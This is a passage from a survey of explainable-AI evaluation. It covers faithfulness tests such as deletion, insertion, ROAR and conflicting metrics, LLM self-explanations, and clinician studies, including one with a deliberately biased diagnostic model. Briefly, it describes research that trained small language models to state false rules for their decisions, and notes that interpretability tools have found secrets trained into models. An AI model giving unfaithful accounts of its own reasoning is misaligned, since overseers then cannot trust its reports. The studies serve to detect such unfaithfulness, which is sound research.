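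Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, calls for a similar comparison. Wang discusses language models that explain people's decisions, and distinguishes predicting a choice, generating a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Suppose a model predicts which gamble a person will take and mentions loss aversion. A system that had only seen the choice could have supplied the same textbook term. Before crediting the model with an explanation, researchers would have to name the supposed cause, change it (by shifting what counts as a loss, for instance), and show that the account predicts the result better than a system that only supplies rationales for choices it has seen. Wang accepts that people's accounts of their own choices are often after-the-fact stories too, but replies that this is why psychologists treat those accounts as data to check.

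The argument also applies to a model's account of its own answers, but there the missing evidence is much easier to get, because anyone with access can change the input and run the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models for the smallest edit to a text that would change their answer, then submitted the edited text. Larger models were much more likely to propose edits that did change their answers.

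### Models with a known rule

Another solution is to build the true reason into the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to randomly chosen decision trees. Each input had ten named fields, and each tree used one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to state the true rule, as in "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to state a false rule about different fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

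A language model acting as the investigator saw ten inputs with their answers and tried to predict the answers to the other 90. Sometimes it also had one other source of information. The table shows its accuracy, and each figure is uncertain by about two points.

| Additional information | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
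| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

If the model states its true rule, asking it for the rule works at least as well as any method that reads the internals. Asking might have worked even better if the investigator had seen more than the first ten tokens of each reason, since ten are probably too few for a rule with four conditions. If the stated rule is false, asking doesn't help and may do slight harm. Relevance patching, a relative of LRP, is useful in all three situations and is the best choice for an investigator who doesn't know which kind of model she has.

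The gains are small for such a favourable case, with named fields and simple rules. The models were also small, and Zhong and colleagues had deliberately trained them to give the false explanations. The table shows how much harm a false explanation can do, but not how often ordinary models give one.

### Words for a network's internal features

Methods that read a model's internals don't depend on the truth of what the model writes. At each token, a network's layers produce thousands of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a short list of active "features" from a large dictionary. The list can be largely faithful to the activations, since they can be approximately reconstructed from it. To a doctor, however, an entry such as "feature 20,317 at strength 4.1" is clearly a quasi-explanation.

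The feature therefore needs a label, such as "abnormal chromatin", which another language model usually writes after reading passages in which the feature is active. All the medical meaning the doctor sees comes from this label, just as the concept "mast" came from the person looking at the heatmap. The label may be too broad, for example if the feature responds only to the phrase "abnormal chromatin" and not to descriptions of cells that have it. The label also describes only what the feature responds to, not how the feature affects the network's answer. The feature could push the answer towards or away from "malignant", or have no effect.

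Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in their own data. After they controlled for which field it was and its value, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores based on sparse-autoencoder features.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested written descriptions of models' internals on behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted in them. Their software looks for odd responses, edits the prompt and counts how often the odd behaviour recurs. In one case, parameter names misled a model about the range of a function. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b".

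The researchers then asked another model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. This model saw the conversation, either alone or with access to one of three tools: labelled features, free descriptions of the activations, or a model trained to answer questions about them. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two networks studied. The descriptions usually named both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the free descriptions stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

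The same kinds of tool have helped to find secrets that researchers trained into a model, probably because the secret appears as a concept that didn't come from the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt among many other things, and the hard part is identifying it. All three tools read only activations, so methods that trace the computation itself might do better, although circuit tracing didn't in *Pando*.

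Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and this ability carried over to new kinds of prompt. A different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so they found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. When they trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

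### Instructions that are the model

*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) avoids the gap between model and explanation by making the written text the model. In Narrative Learning, one language model, the overseer, writes instructions for classifying cases. A second, usually cheaper model, the underling, applies them to each case separately. The overseer then receives the accuracy of the instructions, with examples of right and wrong answers, and rewrites them. This continues until three rounds bring no improvement. The final classifier takes a majority vote among three sets of instructions.

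One set, for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, has four steps. The first three predict death for passengers with four or more siblings or spouses aboard, males aged 3.33 or over who boarded at Southampton, and females who boarded at Queenstown on a fare below 7.7. The fourth predicts that everyone else survived. A person can follow these steps and get the same answer as the underling, which is Baker's test of an explainable model.

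Other instructions fail that test. One set calls for "quadratic scoring with asymmetric uncertainty zones" without giving a formula, and another calls for balancing each factor's contribution carefully. Such instructions do not determine an answer, so the underling, which is a black box, has to fill the gap. Baker reports that weaker underlings sometimes misread the instructions and that even strong ones received some that were impossible to apply.

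The underling may also use knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Partly for this reason, Baker disguised a 569-case Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset as a survey of exoplanets. Without the disguise, the underling could classify tumours from what it had read about cancer, and the instructions would no longer be the whole model. A hospital would have to use the real names, so the problem would return.

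Baker claims that Narrative Learning is more accurate than six standard readable methods on five of six datasets. On the Wisconsin data, Baker reports 89.4% accuracy for Narrative Learning and 85.2% for a decision tree. But the same table lists 38.9% for a baseline that always predicts the more common class, which should be right about 63% of the time on these data, so the accuracy figures are not reliable.

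A user can check whether the text is the whole model by giving the instructions to several language models and comparing their answers. The Titanic rules should pass this test easily. They are so precise that they could also run as a few lines of ordinary code, and a language model would then be needed only to write them.

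## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

To test an explanation such as a heatmap or a list of scores, researchers change something, such as the input or the training data, and check whether the result fits the explanation. They can't have two readers follow the explanation and compare their answers, as they could with written instructions, and for most models nobody knows the right explanation to compare it with.

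| Test | What changes | What researchers measure | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The top-ranked features, replaced one after another | How fast the output falls | The output depends on those features |
| Insertion | An empty input, to which the top-ranked features return | How fast the output recovers | Those features go far towards producing the output |
| Retraining after removal | All the data, which lose their top-ranked features | The accuracy of a new model | The features held information that the rest lack |
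| Stability | The input, very slightly | How far the explanation moves | The explanation doesn't hinge on noise |
| Agreement | The explanation method | The overlap between explanations | The result doesn't hinge on the choice of method |
| Known answer | The data or the model, built around a chosen rule | The match with that rule | The method works on cases of this kind |

### Deleting the top-ranked features

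Samek and colleagues proposed a deletion test for photographs in 2015. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the one that the heatmap ranked highest. They ran the network again after each replacement. If f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the output for the intact photograph and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) the output after k replacements, the score for L replacements is

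[1/(L + 1)] Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

averaged over all the photographs. A steep early fall gives a high score. They replaced 100 squares, about 16% of the picture, in 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. As a control they also replaced squares in random order, because spoiling any sixth of a picture will lower the output somewhat. LRP, which some of them had helped to invent, did best on all three collections. On one of them, gradient maps did worse than the random order.

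Many researchers now combine deletion with insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the common practice of subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a higher score is better.

A model with five inputs is enough to work through a deletion test. Let the inputs be the brightness of five pixels, and let the output be

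6x₁ + 5x₂ + 4x₃ + 3x₄ + 2x₅.

For a photograph with the values 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, the five terms are 12, 15, 16, 18 and 20, and the output is 81. The plain gradient ranks the pixels by their coefficients, so pixel 1 comes first and pixel 5 last. Gradient × input ranks them by the terms, which gives the opposite order. Suppose each pixel is one unit brighter than its average over the training photographs, so the averages are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9.

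| Substitute | Order of deletion | Output after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 deletions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | Gradient | 69, 54, 38, 20, 0 | 36.2 |
| Black (0) | Gradient × input | 61, 43, 27, 12, 0 | **28.6** |
| The pixel's average | Gradient | 75, 70, 66, 63, 61 | **67.0** |
| The pixel's average | Gradient × input | 79, 76, 72, 67, 61 | 71.0 |

A lower average is better, so gradient × input scores better when the replacement pixels are black, and the gradient scores better when they are average. Suppose pixel 5 always shows bright sky in the training photographs. Replacing it with black means testing the rankings on pictures with a black spot in the sky, which are unlike anything in the training data. A linear formula continues in a straight line for such pictures, but a network's output could be almost anything, because training did not constrain it there.

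Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for linear models in general. Replacing deleted pixels with black favours gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, while adding random noise to them favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. They then used eleven substitutes to rank more than 15 methods on a standard image network, and the deletion ranking depended heavily on the substitute.

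The insertion ranking was steadier, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of the substitute, and 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. For most substitutes, the network classified even this starting image as some object with high confidence. Picard and colleagues found no ordinary substitute that avoided the problem, since those that removed more information also produced stranger images. A realistic image generator can restore the evidence that was removed. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow.

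Møller and colleagues report a more reassuring result. Three methods' scores varied depending on which of three substitutes was used, but the methods' ranking stayed the same. With only three methods, though, there were few ways the ranking could have changed.

### Retraining on the altered data

One remedy for strange inputs is to train a network on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images. They called this ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

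Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unlike its training data, not from lost information. In the test with retraining, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better: VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients, and a version of SmoothGrad that squares them before averaging.

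Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a flaw in ROAR. Blurring a heatmap improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so cannot add information about the model. This is probably because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a network can compensate for scattered gaps more easily than for one large hole. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, though neither choice depends on the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of those two methods' lead may be due to the shape of the regions they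 removed.

ROAR also trains a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a network recognises boats by a caption in the corner. A faithful heatmap marks the caption, but a network retrained without captions can learn to recognise the boats themselves. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

### Data with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made this order look good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative features. They took this as evidence that retraining lets the test evaluate the order correctly.

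Which test is right depends on whether the question is about the model or the data. In these data, all 16 features share a source of noise. The 12 uninformative features are suppressors, like the empty jam jar, and a linear model fitted by least squares uses them to cancel the noise in the other four. The tested model was fitted this way, so it did rely on those 12 features, as the simple deletion test indicated. But the data also allow a retrained model to do without them, as ROAR indicated, because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves.

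Knowing the right answer about the data therefore doesn't always mean knowing what the model computes. To know that, researchers have to control the model's computation, as *Pando* did by training language models on chosen decision trees. *XAI-Units* (2025) applies the programmer's idea of a unit test, a small check with a known result, to methods that score features. It points out that without a known answer, most metrics show only how methods compare with one another, so even the best of them could be bad.

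A method that succeeds on a small artificial problem may still fail on photographs or patient data. Failure on the small problem is more informative, because a method that misses a rule with two conditions is unlikely to do better on a network with millions of weights.

### Small changes and second opinions

A stability test adds a little noise to the input and measures how much the explanation changes, on average or at most. An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. In Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues' *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of a network's layers, was consistently stable but poor at locating objects. A faithful explanation may also have to change when the input changes slightly. If a model's threshold for clump thickness is 8.5, a change from 8 to 9 can be small for the patient but still alter the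 reason for the output.

Some explanation methods draw random samples, so their scores vary between runs on the same input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation for LIME before testing the effect of replacing exact numbers with bins. With three equal-width bins, SHAP's scores typically shifted by about 5% of their total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially while the predicted probability hardly changed. With five or more bins, LIME's scores shifted no more than they did between two runs on the same input. The top three features always kept their places, so a doctor who read only those would not have noticed the changes.

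Explanation methods often disagree about the same case. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) frequently contradicted each other on four real datasets. Some of these contradictions may arise only because the methods use different reference cases, but users usually aren't told this and have no way to decide which method to follow.

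*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) varied the model instead of the method. Accurate models that gave the same prediction still differed in which features mattered, and the paper attributes the difference to the kind of model. As in Li's credit simulation, each set of scores can be true of its own model without being a fact about the patient.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also compares similarly accurate models. It uses their explanations to predict how two models should respond when a feature changes, then checks this with software, so it doesn't need a right answer to compare against. For both LIME and SHAP, about 14% of the applicable pairs broke the expected relation.

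### Why the measures conflict

Two common measures treat an explanation as a short list of features. *Sufficiency* is how far the model's output falls when only the listed features are kept, so a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when only the listed features are removed, so a large fall is good. Suppose a model returns 1 if findings A and B are both abnormal or if C and D are both abnormal, and all four are abnormal in a particular patient.

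| Explanation | Fall when only these remain | Fall when only these go |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| A and C | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

A and B together guarantee the output, and making A and C normal is enough to change it. The list of A and B and the list of A and C both give true information about the model, but each measure gives one list a perfect score and the other the worst possible score.

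Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures. The third is *infidelity*, which applies to numerical scores φ. It alters the input x by random amounts I and averages

(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

where s is the model's output. The first term is the change that the scores predict, and the bracket is the change that occurs.

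They argue that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation is used for. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. An applicant who wants to know what stood in her way is better served by a list of reasons whose removal would change the decision than by a list that merely guarantees it. But when Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons, they could justify only some of its choices from the purpose of the notices and had to leave others open.

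### Which methods lead

Benchmarks from 2026 confirm that faithfulness measures often conflict in practice. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different measures rank explanation methods for models that read documents. One measure correlated with several others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while the measures infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding by Richard Tomsett and colleagues that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another.

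*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 explanation methods by 24 measures on a network that predicts whether a cancer will return. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were in the top three for faithfulness, simplicity and agreement with the tumour's position, but their average ranks for stability were 10.4 and 9.4.

Ranking first for faithfulness is weak evidence that a method is more faithful than the others. Across the ten faithfulness measures, each method's ranks had a standard deviation between 3.5 and 5.0, while ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13 have a standard deviation of 3.7. The methods' average ranks also differed by about as much as chance would produce. The agreement with the tumour's position may be due to the network's input, which was an average of two scans and an outline of the tumour. The tumour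 was therefore already bright, which favours methods that multiply by the input.

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight image networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not carry over reliably to transformers, the attention-based networks that have replaced them in many uses. Grad-CAM and its relatives were best at locating objects on the convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. Their success was partly an artefact of the test, which counted a hit anywhere inside a box around the object. A stricter test against the object's exact outline showed that they had not located the objects precisely.

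In Møller and colleagues' comparison, Ra-NEM had the highest deletion-and-insertion score, which is the score they trained it for. Ra-NEM is a network that learns to rank pixels so that the top ones preserve the output of the network being explained. Averaged over four image networks, it scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times, and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM was also the most stable method, and its heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the weights of the network being explained.

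Ra-NEM's result still has some value even though it was trained for the test, because the test images were new and the training did not guarantee a high rank: Ra-NEM came fifth on one of the networks. But its training used the same black and blurred substitutes as the test. If a network responds oddly to black patches, Ra-NEM can learn to place them where they most disrupt the network's prediction, and the score will not show whether it did this or found the evidence the network uses.

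### An explanation as a hypothesis

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) regard a heatmap as a measurement, not an explanation. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what the model does, and require it to predict the model's outputs on new cases. A good explanation must be open to criticism, hard to vary, and independent of the authority of whoever proposed it.

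One example is a classifier trained on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It does well on held-out photographs from the same collection but fails on photographs from elsewhere. Investigation shows that it ignores the animals and is a good classifier of meadows and deserts. This explanation is hard to vary because it would no longer predict the outputs if "meadow" were replaced with "airplane".

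The hypotheses "the model recognises camels" and "the model recognises deserts" make the same predictions on ordinary photographs. Only an unusual case, such as a camel in a meadow, can distinguish them. A hypothesis can therefore score well on average and still be wrong if nobody has tested it on cases where rival hypotheses make different predictions.

Schirris and colleagues applied the idea to an existing network that estimates risk from microscope slides of bowel cancer. Earlier analyses suggested that disorganised tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers built a viewer that moves a window across a slide and shows how the score changes as a new feature comes into view:

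- Healthy glands raised the score, which contradicts the explanation.
- Immune cells raised it in one place and often went with low scores elsewhere.
- Fat cells among the tumour cells raised it consistently, as predicted.

The window shows only real tissue, so this test needs no artificial substitute. The test is still imperfect, because whenever something enters the window on one side, something else leaves on the other.

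They also compared whole explanations. GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, described 132 patches of tissue. It then used each description and a proposed explanation to predict whether the network's score was high or low. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Explanation supplied | All 132 patches | The 29 most extreme |
|---|---|---|
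| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Reversing the explanation reversed the predictions, so GPT-4o was basing them on the text it received and not on its own medical knowledge. But it predicted no better with the detailed explanation than with a single line about tumour and immune cells. That line would probably predict the outputs of any competent cancer model, so it reveals little about this one. The detailed explanation still contained the claim about well-organised tissue that the healthy glands contradicted. The researchers had not yet shown that correcting an explanation in the viewer improves predictions.

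### What a perfect score leaves open

Tests of faithfulness don't check whether a model has learned its intended task or whether an explanation uses terms people can understand. The explanation "It separates meadows from deserts" could pass every such test, and the classifier would still be useless for telling cows from camels. A complete list of a network's weights would also pass, but it would still be a quasi-explanation.

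The finding about fat cells is also not yet what Afroogh and colleagues call a scientific explanation, which connects a prediction to causes, domain knowledge or experimental evidence. A pathologist can learn from it what raises this network's score, but not whether patients whose tumours grow into fat fare worse.

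## Testing whether explanations help people

Whether an explanation helps people depends on what they can do with it, and comparing the explanation with the model can't show that. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the last of which requires a test on people. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

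### Measuring comprehension

Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, knew of no documented attempt to demonstrate the ultra-strong criterion. They blamed the lack of a way to measure comprehension, and borrowed one from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. For a rule P and a group of people S, their main measures are:

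- **Comprehensibility**, C(S, P): the mean accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the rule briefly and without seeing it again.
- **Inspection time**, T(S, P): the mean time they spend studying the rule before using it.
- **Textual complexity**, Sz(P): how many times predicates (names of properties or relations, such as "father"), functions and variables occur in the rule.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues adopt all three in their 2020 survey as part of a mathematical basis for interpretability.

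In the first experiment, 78 students of cognitive science saw a family tree and the rules for four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each rule used "p" as the name of its relation, and the students answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. Some students saw ordinary words and first names, and others saw codes such as "q1" for "father". The page with the first question showed the rule again, so the scores measure how well students applied a rule more than how well they remembered it.

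Textual complexity was a poor guide to difficulty. Defining a great-grandparent using only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules, one for each possible sequence of parents, with a complexity of 96. Adding a term for "father or mother" reduces this to three rules and a complexity of 24. Yet the extra term raised scores only among students who saw codes and had not yet tried to name the relation, and even that evidence was weak (p = 0.09). The rules for "ancestor" have a complexity of 30 at most, but a reader has to apply them repeatedly to their own results. Students averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on "ancestor" and 6.2 on "great-grandparent". They always did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may account for some of the difference.

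Students who spent longer on a rule tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38). Those who correctly named the relation a rule defined scored higher. On "ancestor", they averaged 5.8, compared with 3.1 for those who named it wrongly.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues made up a branch of chemistry with the same structure as the grandparent relation, and a program called Metagol learned its rules from examples. One of the 22 students who tried to work out the rules from the examples succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on the questions, and 5.2 after reading Metagol's rules. Another 21 students, who read the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.3.

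The score of 1.8 makes the gain look larger than it was. Students who guessed every answer would average about 3, so many must have chosen "don't know". The rules still helped compared with guessing. Because this chemistry doesn't exist, the students had no prior knowledge of it, so in the survey's terms the rules were explainable to them but not explained.

### When an explanation makes people worse

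Explanations can also do harm, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Most people already played noughts and crosses too well to improve, so the researchers disguised it as a game about islands and resources. Players chose a move in 15 positions before training and 15 afterwards. A third of the positions could be won in one move, a third in two and a third in three. During training everybody saw the right answers, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covers 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were near the average.

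The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who saw them did better than those who taught themselves (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, their scores fell after the training (p = 0.005).

The explanation for a two-move win fits in a sentence: choose the move that gives you two lines with only one place left to fill, while your opponent has none. A three-move win takes seven linked rules. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation does harm when a learner would have to search through too many possible sets of rules. If there are m templates for rules, p basic concepts and at most j conditions in a rule, the number of possible sets of n rules is

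mⁿ p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are 32ⁿ possible sets of n rules, or about a thousand sets of two rules and 34 billion sets of seven. They also propose that an explanation cannot help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. This would account for the one-move wins, where a player only has to spot the winning place.

The estimate of how many rules people can take in comes from participants' written descriptions of their own strategies. Few online participants could describe more than two rules, and few students could describe more than four. These limits therefore come from the same experiment they are meant to explain, and they need to be tested on a different task. But if they are even roughly right, a decision-tree branch with fifty conditions has far more than anyone could learn from.

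Writing such explanations by hand takes an expert, so Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write them. Participants learned to choose the best first test for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. If any of eight parts might be faulty, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while one that checks a single part yields 0.54 bits. Forty people learned only from examples with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read an expert's short explanations instead. All of them then solved new circuit problems and two problems with the same structure, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

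The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three problems. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those who read the expert's explanations did better on circuits than those in either of the other groups. The researchers had not planned this comparison and the subgroups were small, so they call the result exploratory, and it needs repeating.

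The researchers had also used three language models to grade the explanations. The models gave the new explanations higher grades than the hand-made texts from earlier experiments, including the island-game texts, which had taught people something. Some explanations with high grades ignored the circuit's structure altogether, and the researchers rejected these by hand because the error was so serious.

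### Predicting, deciding and rating

Experiments on explanations ask people to do one of three things.

| Task | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for new cases | Whether people understand the model | Whether the model is any good |
| Make a decision with the model's help | Whether decisions improve | Whether people judged the advice or just followed it |
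| Rate the explanation | What people think of it | Whether they can use it and whether it is true |

Suppose a doctor reads that clump thickness and bland chromatin each contributed ½ to the output "malignant". She may well rate this explanation as clear, because she knows both terms and the numbers add up. But she can't use it to predict the output for a patient with thick clumps and normal chromatin, because a model that requires both features to be abnormal gives the same scores as a model that requires only one. Doctors' ratings would expose the crudest quasi-explanations, such as "hidden unit 212 was active", which any doctor would rate poorly, but not those that attach familiar names to numbers with no medical meaning.

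People may even trust an explanation with no content. In a 2019 laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. One group got no reasons for the recommendations, another got real reasons, and a third got placebos, which were worded like reasons but conveyed no information. The placebos produced about as much trust as the real reasons. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it is enough to show that trust is poor evidence of understanding.

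Doctors' opinions of an explanation may also be unrelated to its effect on them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, a model's suggestion, or the suggestion with the importance of each feature. The model's suggestions changed the doses significantly, but adding the importance scores did not increase their influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

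In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 breast cancer clinicians varying amounts of explanation. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. Some self-reported measures, such as familiarity with AI, varied with the clinicians' gender, age and experience, but the behavioural measures did not.

Ratings can also change after people use a model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from scans. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such models in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterwards. A survey that only described the model to them would have recorded the higher figure.

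Many studies still use questionnaires to assess things that researchers could measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes questions for clinicians about whether a system "distinguishes normal and tumor brain images successfully" and whether a tool improved their accuracy in grading spleen injuries. Researchers could measure both using scans with known diagnoses.

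### Clinicians with a biased model

Explanations matter most when the model is wrong, because a doctor who can see that its reasons are bad can ignore its advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

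Each clinician judged two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the models' predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations. Each figure in the last column is the baseline plus the reported change.

| Help given | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
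|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

Accuracy here means the share of all assessments that were correct, according to The Hospitalist. If each disease counts as a separate yes-or-no assessment, tossing a coin would score 50%, so the biased model cut the clinicians' advantage over chance by about half.

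With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of it. However, the estimate is close to the 1.5 points that explanations added with the standard model. If clinicians had used them to spot bad advice, the benefit would probably have been much larger with the biased model than with the standard one.

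The losses were also much larger than the gains. By these estimates, a hospital would gain nothing from using a model without explanations if the model was biased in this way for a fifth of its patients. With explanations, the break-even point would be about a third. Both figures are rough because the intervals are wide, but a hospital would have to know how often its model is wrong to tell whether using it would help.

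Sarah Jabbour, the first author, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that this is because the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A clinician who sees a marked area on an X-ray must work out what the model found there, as with the mast in the survey's boat photograph, and may assume it found what a colleague would have.

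### Studies in which explanations helped

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made people more accurate. But the advice came from a mock-up, and the researchers showed only cases in which it was correct. Anything that made people follow the advice more often, presumably even a placebo explanation, would therefore have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different consequences, and they recommend testing cases where the advice is wrong.

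Explanations of real models usually bring only small gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. The review also mentions a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for being understandable and trustworthy. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

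The kind of explanation seems to matter. In another of the review's better studies, 118 people saw LIME explanations, LRP explanations or counterfactual images. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so a radiologist might get more out of a heatmap than they did.

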